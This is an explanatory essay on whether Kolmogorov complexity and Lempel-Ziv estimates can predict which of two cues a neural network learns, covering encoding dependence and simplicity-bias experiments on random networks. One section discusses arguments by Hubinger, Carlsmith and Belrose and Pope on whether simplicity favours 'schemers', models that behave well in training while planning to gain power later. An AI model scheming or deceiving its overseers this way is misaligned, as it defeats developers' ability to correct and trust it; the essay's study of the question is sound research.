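# Why description-length predictions are rarely tested on networks that must choose between two cues

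## What would it mean to predict a network's choice of cue from description length?

Training a neural network to classify images means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. These examples rarely determine what the network will output for a new kind of image. Suppose every object in the training set is either red and round, with the label 1, or green and square, with the label 0. The rules "red means 1" and "round means 1" both fit these data perfectly. When tested on a green, round object, the network will output 0 if it uses colour and 1 if it uses shape, and both answers are consistent with the training set.

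A cue is any property of the input that can be used to predict the training label. In this example, colour and shape are both cues. Red round objects and green square objects are agreement inputs, because the two cues predict the same label for each object. Green round objects and red square objects are disagreement inputs. An experiment with a competing-cue design trains a network only on agreement inputs, then tests it on disagreement inputs to see which cue it adopted.

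Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran such an experiment on computer-drawn shapes that varied in colour, form, size and orientation. Each property had three categories, and in training all four varied together, so each predicted the label equally well. At test they mixed the properties freely and counted how often the output matched each cue. A network that always follows colour would score 100% on colour and one third, the chance level, on each of the other properties. Two of their three architectures came very close to those scores. The third, a convolutional network, also followed colour most of the time but showed some influence from the other cues, so a network may rely on a mixture of cues. The order of preference varied little over ten random starting points. Scimeca and colleagues explained this order by the cues' Kolmogorov complexity,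 a measure of description length.

The training data don't determine which rule a network learns. Even with two cues of two values each, training fixes the output for two of the four combinations and leaves the other two free, so four rules fit: colour, shape, "red and round", and "red or round". The number of rules that fit grows quickly as the number of possible inputs increases. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose input is seven binary digits, giving 128 possible inputs. A training set that covers 64 of them is compatible with 2^64 different functions, roughly 2 × 10^19. A learner's inductive bias is whatever, apart from the data, makes it end up with one of these functions rather than another. The hypothesis here is that this bias favours functions with shorter descriptions.

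### Kolmogorov complexity

A description length is the number of bits needed to state a rule or data in a given language or code. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer if given the right program. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. To apply K to a rule, one can list, in a fixed order, the labels the rule assigns to all possible inputs and take the K of that string.

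No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one did. Then a programmer could use it as a subroutine in a search program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose K exceeds one million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The search program consists of the subroutine, a loop and the number one million, perhaps 10,000 bits altogether, yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. If the subroutine makes the search program longer than a million bits, a larger threshold gives the same contradiction, because the number of bits needed to write the threshold grows much more slowly than the threshold itself.

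Trying all programs from the shortest upwards doesn't get around this, because some never halt and no general method identifies which. An upper bound is always available, because K(x) is no greater than the length of any program that prints x. Experimenters therefore use computable stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new phrases in a string.

K also depends on the computer, or equivalently on the reference language in which one writes the programs. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each published a version in the 1960s, and *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, notes that many regard the theorem as the field's beginning. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

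|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses the fact that a program in V will run in U if a V-interpreter, written in U, is put in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so c depends only on the two languages. This constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can matter for a rule like "red means 1", which may take only a few dozen bits. An interpreter can easily be longer than that.

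### From program length to odds

Levin's coding theorem connects description length with probability. Suppose a universal computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the probability that the computer prints x is the sum of 2^(−n) over all programs that print x. (The theorem requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, which keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.) The shortest such program has length K(x) and contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum. Levin proved that the longer programs increase this by at most a constant factor, so random programs output x with a probability of about 2^(−K(x)).

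A network with random weights isn't a universal computer, and the guarantee is weaker for other random processes. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) states that 2^(−K) dominates every computable probability distribution up to a constant factor. A complex output therefore cannot be very probable, but a simple output may still be improbable. The simplicity bound that researchers have tested on randomly sampled networks is one-sided in the same way.

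To get a prediction about cues one has to assume more. Write P(f) for the prior over functions, the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f, and suppose that P(f) really is proportional to 2^(−K(f)). Suppose also that training acts roughly like Bayesian updating, which keeps the functions that fit the training data S and discards the rest. Mingard and colleagues spell out the consequence. A function that fits every label has likelihood 1, so among such functions all the differences in posterior probability come from the prior. For a colour rule f₁ and a shape rule f₂ that both fit perfectly,

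P(f₁ | S) / P(f₂ | S) = P(f₁) / P(f₂) = 2^(K(f₂) − K(f₁)).

Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so a gap of 10 bits gives 1,024 to 1 and 20 bits gives about a million to 1. A small difference in length therefore produces a very sharp prediction, which also makes the prediction fragile. For example, suppose an invented language, A, has a built-in command for reading the colour of a pixel, and another, B, lacks that command but has one for tracing outlines.

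| Language | Colour rule | Shape rule | Predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 bits | 50 bits | about 1,000 to 1 for colour |
| B | 72 bits | 54 bits | about 260,000 to 1 for shape |

Moving from language A to language B adds 32 bits to one rule and 4 bits to the other, which reverses the prediction. Both shifts are well within what the invariance theorem allows. The constant factor in the coding theorem makes the odds uncertain in a similar way, since it can differ between the two rules. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern what happens as objects grow long. They don't justify comparing two short rules unless the gap between them is large compared with the constants, or there is an independent reason to count in one language rather than another.

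The formula also predicts a frequency rather than a single outcome. At 1,000 to 1, training the same architecture many times from fresh random weights should produce about one network that follows shape for every thousand that follow colour (ignoring mixtures and all the other functions that fit). Ten runs that all follow colour are consistent with this, but they would be only slightly more surprising if the true gap were 5 bits. Three networks in ten following shape would come close to refuting the prediction. An experiment of ordinary size can therefore check the direction of the prediction much better than its magnitude.

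### When the cues do not fit equally well

Outside the laboratory two cues seldom fit the data equally well, and description length has a standard way to trade fit against simplicity. The minimum description length principle, in its two-part form, recommends the rule with the smallest total of

bits for the rule + bits for the labels, given the rule.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes this kind of split as one between meaningful information in the data and accidental noise. If the rule predicts every label, the label bits are zero. If it makes mistakes, the description has to list them. For example, if there are 1,000 training images with two possible labels and the shape rule gets ten wrong, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten mistakes, so identifying the right set takes about 78 bits. A colour rule that made no mistakes could therefore be about 78 bits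 longer than the shape rule and give the same total description length.

In a competing-cue design both cues fit every label, the label bits vanish for both, and only the rule bits can decide. This is why the design looks like such a direct test of the hypothesis. It is also what exposes the test to the choice of language. In ordinary model selection the label bits grow with the size of the data set, and with enough examples they swamp a disagreement of a few dozen bits about how long the rules are. Here there is nothing to swamp it, however many agreement inputs one adds. (Prequential coding, which sends the labels one at a time while a model learns from those already sent, does not count rule bits separately at all.)

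### The argument about goals

The question matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because some arguments about which goal training will produce have the same structure. Two systems may behave identically throughout training, one because it has the intended goal and the other because it has a different goal that good behaviour serves for now. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, introduces the problem with coloured shapes. He says that a network that could learn either colour or shape always ends up as a colour detector, and that we need the same sort of analysis of inductive bias to know which goal a system would end up with. He then considers two scenarios, in one of which training finds the simplest model that fits the data, more or less regardless of the path it takes.

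Carlsmith (2023) sets out the resulting argument in detail in *Scheming AIs*. He uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Many long-term goals would motivate such a plan, so a training process that favours simplicity can select the simplest of them. A model that is not a schemer needs a more specific goal, which may take more bits to state. Other things being equal, a preference for shorter descriptions would therefore favour the schemer.

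Carlsmith gives this argument little independent weight. He points out that code length depends on the choice of universal machine, and that it isn't clear when one can ignore the constant this introduces. He also doubts that the savings are large. A capable model will have concepts like honesty and reward anyway, so its goal only needs to point to one of them. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient pointer takes about 50 bits on average, and at one parameter per bit the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

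Whether 50 bits is a small amount, though, depends on how simplicity influences which goal a network learns. In the mechanism Carlsmith finds most compelling, a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses, and 50 in a trillion would be negligible. Under a 2^(−K) prior, the same 50 bits would favor the simpler goal by about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects models in proportion to such a prior. Whether it does is an empirical question, and competing-cue experiments are one of the few ways to investigate it.

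Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the simplicity argument altogether. One of their objections is a parody of it, in which simplicity should favour memorising over generalising because a network that memorises its training set can do something very simple everywhere else, such as output a constant. In practice, networks generalise. This objection seems weaker than it looks, at least if simplicity means description length. Elsewhere they mention a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. A program that gives the right sums on those examples and a constant on all other problems has to contain either the 992 answers or a list of the problems on which it should add. If the examples were drawn at random, either one takes more than 14,000 bits. A program that just adds takes about a hundred bits in an ordinary programming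 language.

Their other objection is harder to answer. "Simplicity" is ambiguous, they write, and if it means a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, it is only another word for likelihood. The algebra supports this. If the length of a function is defined as L(f) = −log₂ P(f), with P the network's own prior, the odds formula becomes 2^(L(f₂) − L(f₁)) = P(f₁) / P(f₂), which holds for every network and pair of cues, whatever the network does. Carlsmith has the same worry about what he calls trivial simplicity, which defines "simpler" as "more probable beforehand". Predicting from description length that a network will call the green round object 0 requires choosing the reference language on grounds other than the network's behaviour and counting the bits for both rules in that language.

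## How is description length estimated, and how much depends on the encoding?

Most attempts to count these bits have used Boolean functions, which take n bits as input and output one bit. Such a rule can be written in full as a string of only 2^n bits, called its truth-table string, which lists the output for each input in numerical order. With three inputs the order is 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111, so the rule "output 1 if the second and third inputs are both 1" becomes 00010001. With seven inputs the string has 128 bits, and each possible string defines a different rule, so there are 2^128 rules, or about 3 × 10^38.

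Researchers then estimate the rule's complexity by compressing the string. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a measure based on Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv's 1976 algorithm, and Mingard and colleagues later used the same measure. Lempel-Ziv complexity (LZ) comes in several versions, as *Phenomenology of coupled non linear oscillators* (2018) points out, so the estimate can depend on which version is used.

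The 1976 algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase starts at the first unread digit and grows one digit at a time while the same sequence also occurs starting from an earlier position. The earlier copy may overlap the phrase. The phrase ends with the first digit that makes it new, or at the end of the string if no digit does. The algorithm cuts 00010001 as follows.

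1. The first digit, 0, is new, so it is a phrase by itself.
2. The next digit, 0, has occurred before. So has 00, because a copy starts at the first digit. But 001 has not, so the second phrase is 001.
3. The remaining digits, 0001, repeat the first four. The string ends before anything new turns up, and 0001 is the third phrase.

The forward reading is therefore 0 | 001 | 0001. The backward reading starts from 10001000 and gives 1 | 0 | 001 | 000, which is four phrases. Writing N for the number of phrases and n for the length of the string (not the number of inputs), the formula is

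C_LZ(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2.

The example comes to 3 × 3.5 = 10.5 bits. The factor log₂(n) is roughly the number of bits a compressor would need to encode a repeated phrase by pointing back to one of n positions. Strings of all 0s or all 1s are an exception. The parse would count two phrases for them, but they get log₂(n) bits because, as *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) explains, one only needs to state their length.

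An estimate of 10.5 bits for a string of 8 bits is too high, since one could send the string itself in 8. The same thing happens with longer strings, and Mingard and colleagues found LZ values of up to 179 in 100 million random strings of 128 bits. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* rescales the values so that the simplest string gets 0 bits and the most complex gets the number of bits needed to write it out. With or without rescaling, LZ is better thought of as a score that tends to rise with complexity than as the length of an actual message.

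### The order of the inputs

Consider three rules on seven inputs that each copy one input and ignore the rest.

- "Copy the first input" has a string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. The phrases are 0, then 63 zeros and a one, then the remaining 63 ones. Three phrases at log₂(128) = 7 bits each make 21 bits.
- "Copy the last input" has the string 010101… and the phrases 0, 1 and everything else, which again makes 21 bits.
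- "Copy the fourth input" alternates between eight zeros and eight ones. The phrases are 0, then seven zeros and a one, then seven ones and a zero, then everything else. Four phrases make 28 bits.

Reading the strings backwards doesn't change any of these counts, because reversing each string only swaps its 0s and 1s. The other four inputs in the middle also give 28 bits.

These rules differ only in how the experimenter numbered the inputs. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every first-layer unit through its own weight. If all of those weights come from the same distribution, renumbering the inputs only shuffles interchangeable weights, so a random network computes each of the seven copying rules with the same probability. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, calculated this probability for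 the simplest case, a single-layer network with no threshold term and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. It is 2^(−n)/n!, where n is now the number of inputs, or about 1 in 645,000 for seven inputs. Their calculation is for the rule that copies the last input, but the same steps work for any other. When they sampled such networks with normally distributed weights, the string 0101… and its renumbered versions all had unusually high probabilities.

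Suppose someone trains a fully connected network on inputs whose first and fourth digits always agree, and uses LZ to predict which of the two digits the network will copy. Putting the 7-bit difference into the odds formula gives odds of 128 to 1 in favor of the first digit. Rescaling with a maximum of 179 reduces the difference to about 5 bits and the odds to about 37 to 1. By symmetry, the correct odds are 1 to 1.

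Orders that don't come from renumbering can distort the estimate much more. Listing the 128 inputs in a random order turns "copy the first input" into a random-looking arrangement of 64 ones in 128 places. There are about 2^124 such arrangements, so hardly any of them has a description much shorter than 124 bits. One can also choose the order to suit the rule, listing all the inputs with output 0 before all those with output 1. Any rule that outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs then has an LZ of 21 bits, however complicated it is.

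Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order "is not a feature of the function itself", but say that its effect is negligible if the order is simple, such as numerical order. Mingard and colleagues (2023) add that a much more complex order would misrepresent the function's complexity, because specifying the order would take extra bits.

This is a good reply to the problem of scrambled orders, because specifying one of the 128! orders of 128 input combinations takes about 716 bits, far more than a convenient order could save. It doesn't help with renumbering the seven inputs, though. They have only 5,040 possible numberings, so specifying one takes about 12 bits, and there is no particular reason to treat the standard numbering as the simple one. Calling the effect negligible seems fair when plotting functions on a scale from 7 to almost 180 bits, as these researchers were. But when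 the question is which of two cues will win, the prediction may rest entirely on a 7-bit difference. One could remove this particular artefact by taking the lowest LZ over all 5,040 numberings, which would give every copying rule 21 bits.

### Parity in several languages

Renumbering the inputs does not change the kind of description. Changing the reference language can affect description length much more. The standard example is parity, the rule that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

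One language for Boolean functions is the sum of products, a list of terms joined by OR, where each term joins some inputs or their negations by AND. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a standard algorithm to find a small sum of products for each function and counted its operations. A term can leave out an input only if that input makes no difference when the rest of the term holds. Every input always makes a difference to parity, so each term must include all seven inputs and covers only one row of the truth table. Parity is true in 64 rows, so it needs 64 terms, with 384 ANDs and 63 ORs, or 447 operations before counting negations.

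If the language also has XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, parity takes six operations, combining the first two inputs, then the result with the third, and so on. Without a built-in XOR, parity still takes only 18 ANDs and ORs if the language allows operations to be nested and intermediate results to be reused, because each XOR can be made from a total of three ANDs and ORs plus one negation. Most of the 447 operations therefore come from the two-level format.

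The truth-table string of parity is also very regular. A line or two of ordinary code can generate it by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy with 0 and 1 swapped, until there are 128 digits: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001, and so on. But the LZ algorithm detects only exact repeats, so it cannot encode a block as a swapped copy of an earlier one. It cuts the string into 13 phrases in each direction, which gives an LZ of 91 bits. The table compares parity with four other rules on seven inputs.

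| Rule | LZ (bits) | Label entropy (bits per label) | ANDs and ORs in a sum of products | Two-input gates, XOR allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first input | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the fourth input | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven inputs are 1 | 17.5 | 0.07 | 6 | 6 |
| At least four inputs are 1 | 70 | 1 | 139 | more than 6 |
| An odd number of inputs are 1 | 91 | 1 | 447 | 6 |

Parity and the "at least four" rule change places between columns. Parity is longer by 21 bits of LZ, which the odds formula would turn into about two million to one against it, and more than three times as long as a sum of products. With XOR gates it is shorter. (Six two-input gates can connect seven inputs only if each input enters once. Some gate then has to merge two inputs into a single digit, whereas the "at least four" rule needs to know whether none, one or both of them are 1.)

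Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 16 of the 32 possible cases of five-input parity, and the networks did worse than random guessing on the other 16. Networks trained on 100 of the 128 cases of seven-input parity generalised well. The five-input result suggests that parity is "long" for these networks, which might favour the sum of products over a language with XOR gates. Choosing the language for that reason would mean choosing it by the networks' behaviour, but it could still be a reasonable hypothesis if the next test used rules whose outcome nobody had seen.

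### Where compression fails

A compressor can detect only the kinds of pattern it is designed to detect. The binary digits of π and the output of a good pseudorandom number generator both appear random under LZ, although a fixed program can generate either at any length. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) therefore argues that the simplicity bound should fail for any process that produces many such strings, if complexity is measured by compression. Valle Pérez and colleagues list the absence of pseudorandom outputs among the conditions for the bound and call it perhaps the least understood of them. As evidence that the condition holds, they report that they never saw a function with both high probability and high LZ complexity.

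With seven inputs, the π example matters little in practice, because in most languages a program that computes π is longer than the 128-bit truth table. The problem gets worse with more inputs. With 20 inputs, the truth table has about a million bits, and a function with a program of a few thousand bits could have an LZ complexity close to the maximum.

Something similar may already happen with seven inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues report in a footnote that networks do well on some functions with the maximum LZ. They obtained these target functions by sampling random networks, so the functions probably had some structure that LZ missed. On truly random functions, the networks did no better than an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues conclude that the networks' simplicity bias "captures a notion of complexity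 stronger than LZ".

This may well be right, but it makes LZ harder to use for prediction. If a network learns a function with a high LZ, one can always say that the function was simple in a way the compressor missed. To test the hypothesis, one would have to identify such functions before training.

Short strings cause further problems. For 128-bit strings, LZ moves in steps of half a phrase, or 3.5 bits, and each step corresponds to odds of about 11 to 1. All 3 × 10^38 functions therefore share fewer than 50 possible values between 7 and 179. Mingard and colleagues note that LZ also stretches the top of the scale relative to theory, and they found that such finite-size problems got worse with four and five inputs, whose strings have only 16 and 32 bits. They argue that the stretching hardly affects their main results, which rarely concern the most complex functions. That seems reasonable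 for results about broad trends, but small errors matter more when comparing two particular short rules.

The full truth table of a rule on images is too large to write out and compress. Even if every pixel were black or white, there would be 2^784 possible 28 × 28 images, roughly 10^236. One could list a rule's outputs on a sample of images, but the images have no natural order, and the string would describe the rule only on that sample. Mingard and colleagues say that functions on image data have no easily calculable measure of complexity that is independent of the network. They instead use the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of sampled images for which some small change to the pixels changes the output. This ratio measures how close the images lie to the boundaries between classes, but it isn't a number of bits and doesn't give odds between two cues.

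Cue experiments often use computer-drawn images, so one could take a shortcut and write a truth table over the properties the experimenter varied, such as colour and shape, rather than over pixels. "Copy the colour" and "copy the shape" would then be about equally short. But this leaves out the work of getting from pixels to colour or shape, where one would expect the two rules to differ most.

### Other stand-ins

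The entropy of the labels is the easiest alternative to calculate. If a fraction p of the outputs are 1, it is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits per label. It depends only on p, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter, but four of the five rules in the table get the same value. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions that all had the maximum entropy, and found that the error on unseen inputs still varied a lot and tended to rise with LZ, so LZ measures something that entropy doesn't. Two cues that each give the label 1 half of the time have the same entropy, so entropy can't predict which one a network will use.

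The size of a Boolean expression also stays the same when one renumbers the inputs, which is an advantage over LZ. But as the parity example shows, the size depends on which operations the language has and whether they can be nested.

Hector Zenil and colleagues developed a different approach, the coding theorem method. It runs many very small Turing machines and records how often each short string comes out. It then applies Levin's coding theorem in reverse, treating frequent strings as simple. This can detect patterns that aren't repeats, but it only works directly for very short strings. For longer ones, the block decomposition method cuts the string into blocks and combines their values. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) uses a version whose values for 12-bit strings were precomputed with five-state machines. For 200-bit strings, the range to be covered was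 about 30 to 577 with this method and 1 to 210 with context tree weighting, which predicts each digit from the ones before it and adds up a penalty for its errors. A difference of 20 "bits" doesn't mean the same thing on both scales, so putting either into the odds formula without calibration would be a mistake.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures on functions from 100 million random networks and found that they all correlated, though they differed in which regularities they detected. Defenders of LZ can argue from this that the choice of measure matters little, but measures that correlate over a very wide range can still disagree about any two particular rules, as with parity and "at least four". Erturk and colleagues point out that comparisons of complexity measures have mostly used either benchmark data or uniformly random strings, almost all of which are highly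 complex. They instead sampled strings evenly from every level of complexity and found differences between the measures among simple and moderately complex strings, which ordinary random sampling practically never reaches. These differences are relevant to choosing between cues because the rules one would use as cues are mostly simple.

Another group of measures takes computing time into account. Levin's Kt is the smallest value of

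length of the program + log₂(running time)

over all programs that print the string, so doubling the running time costs one bit. Unlike K, it is computable. Some program that simply prints the string is always available, and its Kt gives a ceiling. A better program must be shorter than the ceiling and must also finish within a known number of steps, so one can run all the candidates and stop them when their time is up. In practice this is hopeless for all but the simplest strings, because confirming a value of 100 bits could take something like 2^100 steps. The result still depends on the machine, too.

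*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a more recent measure of this type. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, as opposed to the part that looks random to that observer. It treats pseudorandom strings more sensibly, since a short program that nobody has time to find doesn't make the data any more predictable. But epiplexity is a property of a data set, and both cues give the same labels on the agreement inputs, so they get the same value there. To compare the cues, one would also have to measure the labels that each gives to the disagreement inputs. One would also have to specify the observer, which brings back much of the problem of choosing a language.

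### Whether the invariance theorem helps

The invariance theorem doesn't limit how much these measures can disagree, because it covers only languages that can run interpreters for each other, which neither the LZ algorithm nor a sum of products can do. For parity with seven inputs, the sum of products has 441 more operations than the version with XOR. With ten inputs it has 5,110 more, and the gap roughly doubles with each further input, so no constant limits it.

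Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes a more general argument of this kind. Solomonoff prediction is an idealised forecasting method that gives a higher prior probability to hypotheses with lower Kolmogorov complexity, so, like K, it depends on the choice of machine and can't be computed. The standard reply to the first problem is that different machines' predictions converge as data accumulate, and the reply to the second is that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that one can't rely on both replies together, because the computable approximations don't always converge. Mingard and colleagues discuss this argument in an appendix, where they claim only a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff's scheme and the way networks learn.

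Even if K could be computed, short strings would still be a problem. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which largely defends Solomonoff's approach, concedes that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. In a competing-cue design, the labels on the agreement inputs are the sequence and the labels on the disagreement inputs are the continuation, so with few enough inputs, one machine predicts colour and another predicts shape. The treatise suggests putting a large body of prior knowledge before the sequence, which makes the whole string long and the choice of machine mostly irrelevant. This is sensible for a scientist, who has such knowledge, but a network that starts from random weights does not, so a prediction that relied on it would need some other reason to apply to the network.

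## What did the experiments on randomly sampled networks test?

Researchers have found evidence that networks have a prior of roughly this kind. They drew the weights of small networks at random, up to ten billion times, and the functions that came up most often had low LZ complexity. The bound they were testing applies to many systems besides networks.

### The simplicity bound

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, asked how much of Levin's coding theorem still holds if an ordinary map replaces the universal computer. One such map takes an RNA sequence to the shape into which the molecule folds. Anyone who has a program for the map and knows the number of inputs can run it on every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give shorter code words to more probable outputs. A standard code gives an output of probability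 P(x) a word of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits. An output that comes from one input in a thousand has a description of about 11 bits, plus a constant for the instructions. So an output without a short description can't be very probable.

This description takes the map as given. If the map is simple, having it for free saves only a few bits, so the ordinary K(x) will do instead. Dingle and colleagues then substituted a computable estimate, K̃, and let two constants absorb what they didn't know. The result is the simplicity bound,

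P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. They estimate a as log₂ of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest K̃ among them. For Boolean functions of seven inputs, with a maximum LZ of about 179, that is 128/179, or about 0.7.

For a network, the relevant map is the parameter-function map, which takes in weights and gives out a function f. The derivation and its practical use depend on five conditions:

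- The map must be simple, meaning that its own description is much shorter than that of a typical output.
- There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can get a larger share than others. RNA chains of 55 bases have about 10^33 possible sequences but only about 10^13 shapes.
- There must be many possible outputs. With RNA chains of around ten bases the pattern was much less clear.
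- The map must be nonlinear, because a linear map can't favour some outputs over others.
- The map must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, which a compressor would mistake for complex ones.

The bound worked well for RNA folding and for models of the body clock, financial trading and plant growth. Dingle and colleagues also built a map that showed no simplicity bias. It multiplies a string of 32 binary digits by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s, then turns negative results into 0 and the rest into 1. Some outputs were far more probable than others, but an output's probability didn't correlate with its complexity. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe and an output takes at most about 32, so this map is far from simple, and the details of the matrix determine which outputs are common. With more regular matrices, simplicity bias appeared only when the matrix had a very short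 description.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the parameter-function map is simple because the information needed to describe a network grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while a typical function's truth table doubles with each extra input. This argument is about large numbers of inputs. With seven inputs, a truth table has 128 bits, or sixteen characters of text, and a program that evaluates a neural network is longer than that in any ordinary programming language. Dingle and colleagues are surprised that the bound works so well on small systems, and conjecture that their asymptotic results hold approximately even well outside the range where they can prove them. For small networks, it seems better to treat the bound as an empirical regularity than as a consequence of a theorem.

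The bound is also only an upper limit. A map that gave all 2^128 Boolean functions the same probability would satisfy it, because the limit is close to that probability only for the most complex functions and higher for the rest. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments for the bound "do not prove that maps are biased", only that any bias will follow it. In 2019 Mingard and colleagues likewise wrote that these arguments presuppose bias, and they mention work by Yang and Salman in which the P(f) of random networks appeared uniform in certain settings. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists deep neural networks among the systems in which researchers have observed simplicity bias. But *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* says that which systems will show it "has yet to be determined", so each kind of network has to be examined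 separately.

### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The researchers drew all the weights at random, recorded the network's truth-table string, and repeated this up to 10^10 times. The fraction of draws that produce a function f is an estimate of P(f).

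Some functions came up many times in 10^10 draws. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in 10^18, so the experiment established the bias that the bound assumes. The frequencies closely followed a law in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. Under this law, the most common function would account for about 1% of all draws. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the law gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10^10 draws can measure only about the top ten, and the rest is extrapolation. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

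They plotted P(f) against LZ for 10^8 draws and found no function with both a high probability and a high LZ. They got similar plots when they replaced LZ with the size of a Boolean expression or with either of two measures of how often the output changes when the input changes slightly. Such plots support the bound, but because the measures all correlate, the plots can't show which one the network's bias follows.

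They then trained networks of the same shape on part of the truth table of a target function and measured the error on the rest, averaging over 500 random starting points and training sets. The error rose with the LZ of the target. Ordinary training often failed to fit every training example, so they used a variant that more often shows the network the examples it fits worst.

To see whether this extends to larger networks, they took a four-layer convolutional network and 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They drew 250 random settings of the weights, each of which assigns a label to every image. With 2^1000 possible labellings, repeats would be too rare to count, so they calculated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that a random network approaches as its layers get wider. The calculated probability correlated strongly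 with the critical sample ratio, which means that random networks are more likely to produce labellings that are stable under small changes to the image. This correlation does not show whether those labellings also have short descriptions.

As with the random matrix, the derivation of the bound doesn't apply directly here, because the map from weights to labels includes the 1,000 images. The images take up about 25 million bits uncompressed, while a labelling takes up 1,000. A network that labels bright images 1 and dark images 0 follows a very short rule, but since the images are in no particular order, its string of labels would look random to a compressor. The argument still limits the probability of labellings that are complex given the images, but nobody has a good way to measure that kind of complexity.

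### Label balance

Part of the bias in Boolean networks has a simpler explanation. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues studied the perceptron, a single-layer network that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. They omitted the threshold term, a constant that networks usually add to the sum. They proved that if positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of input patterns labelled 1 is uniformly distributed. With seven binary inputs, it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 127.

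The proof first draws the sizes of the weights, then their signs. For any set of sizes (ignoring exact ties), each choice of signs leads to a different number of 1s. For example, with two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, there are four choices of signs.

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |
| −1, 2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| 1, −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1, −2 | none | 0 |

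All four choices of signs are equally likely, so the four numbers are too. This holds whatever the sizes are, so the result doesn't depend on the exact distribution of the weights.

Few functions have very unbalanced labels, so each gets a large share of the probability. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128. The perceptron can compute only seven functions that output 1 for a single input combination, and these share another 1/128, an average of 1/896 each. Far more functions output 1 for half of the input combinations, but together they have a probability of no more than 1/128.

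This is a real bias towards simplicity, since one can describe a function with only a few 1s by listing them. But it could produce much of the pattern in the random-sampling plots without any preference for one kind of rule over another. For example, a generator could pick a number of 1s from 0 to 127 uniformly at random, then pick uniformly among the strings with that many 1s. The string of zeros would have a probability of 1/128, and a particular half-and-half string would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−40), which is 37 orders of magnitude lower. In ten billion draws, only functions with at most four 1s or at most four 0s would have an expected count above one, and those strings compress well. A plot of P(f) against LZ would therefore slope downwards. Yet if two cues each give the label 1 half of the time, this generator would be equally likely to produce either cue's function.

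Unlike this generator, real networks also prefer some functions over others with the same balance. Among the perceptron's functions with 64 ones, the rules that copy a single input stand out, and Mingard and colleagues also found large differences in probability among those with 47 ones. Within some groups of equally balanced functions, probability clearly fell as LZ rose. These differences depended on how the experimenter drew the weights, unlike the overall preference for unbalanced labels. Simplicity bias was weaker with uniform weights than with Gaussian ones. Only this less stable part of the bias is relevant to a choice between two balanced cues.

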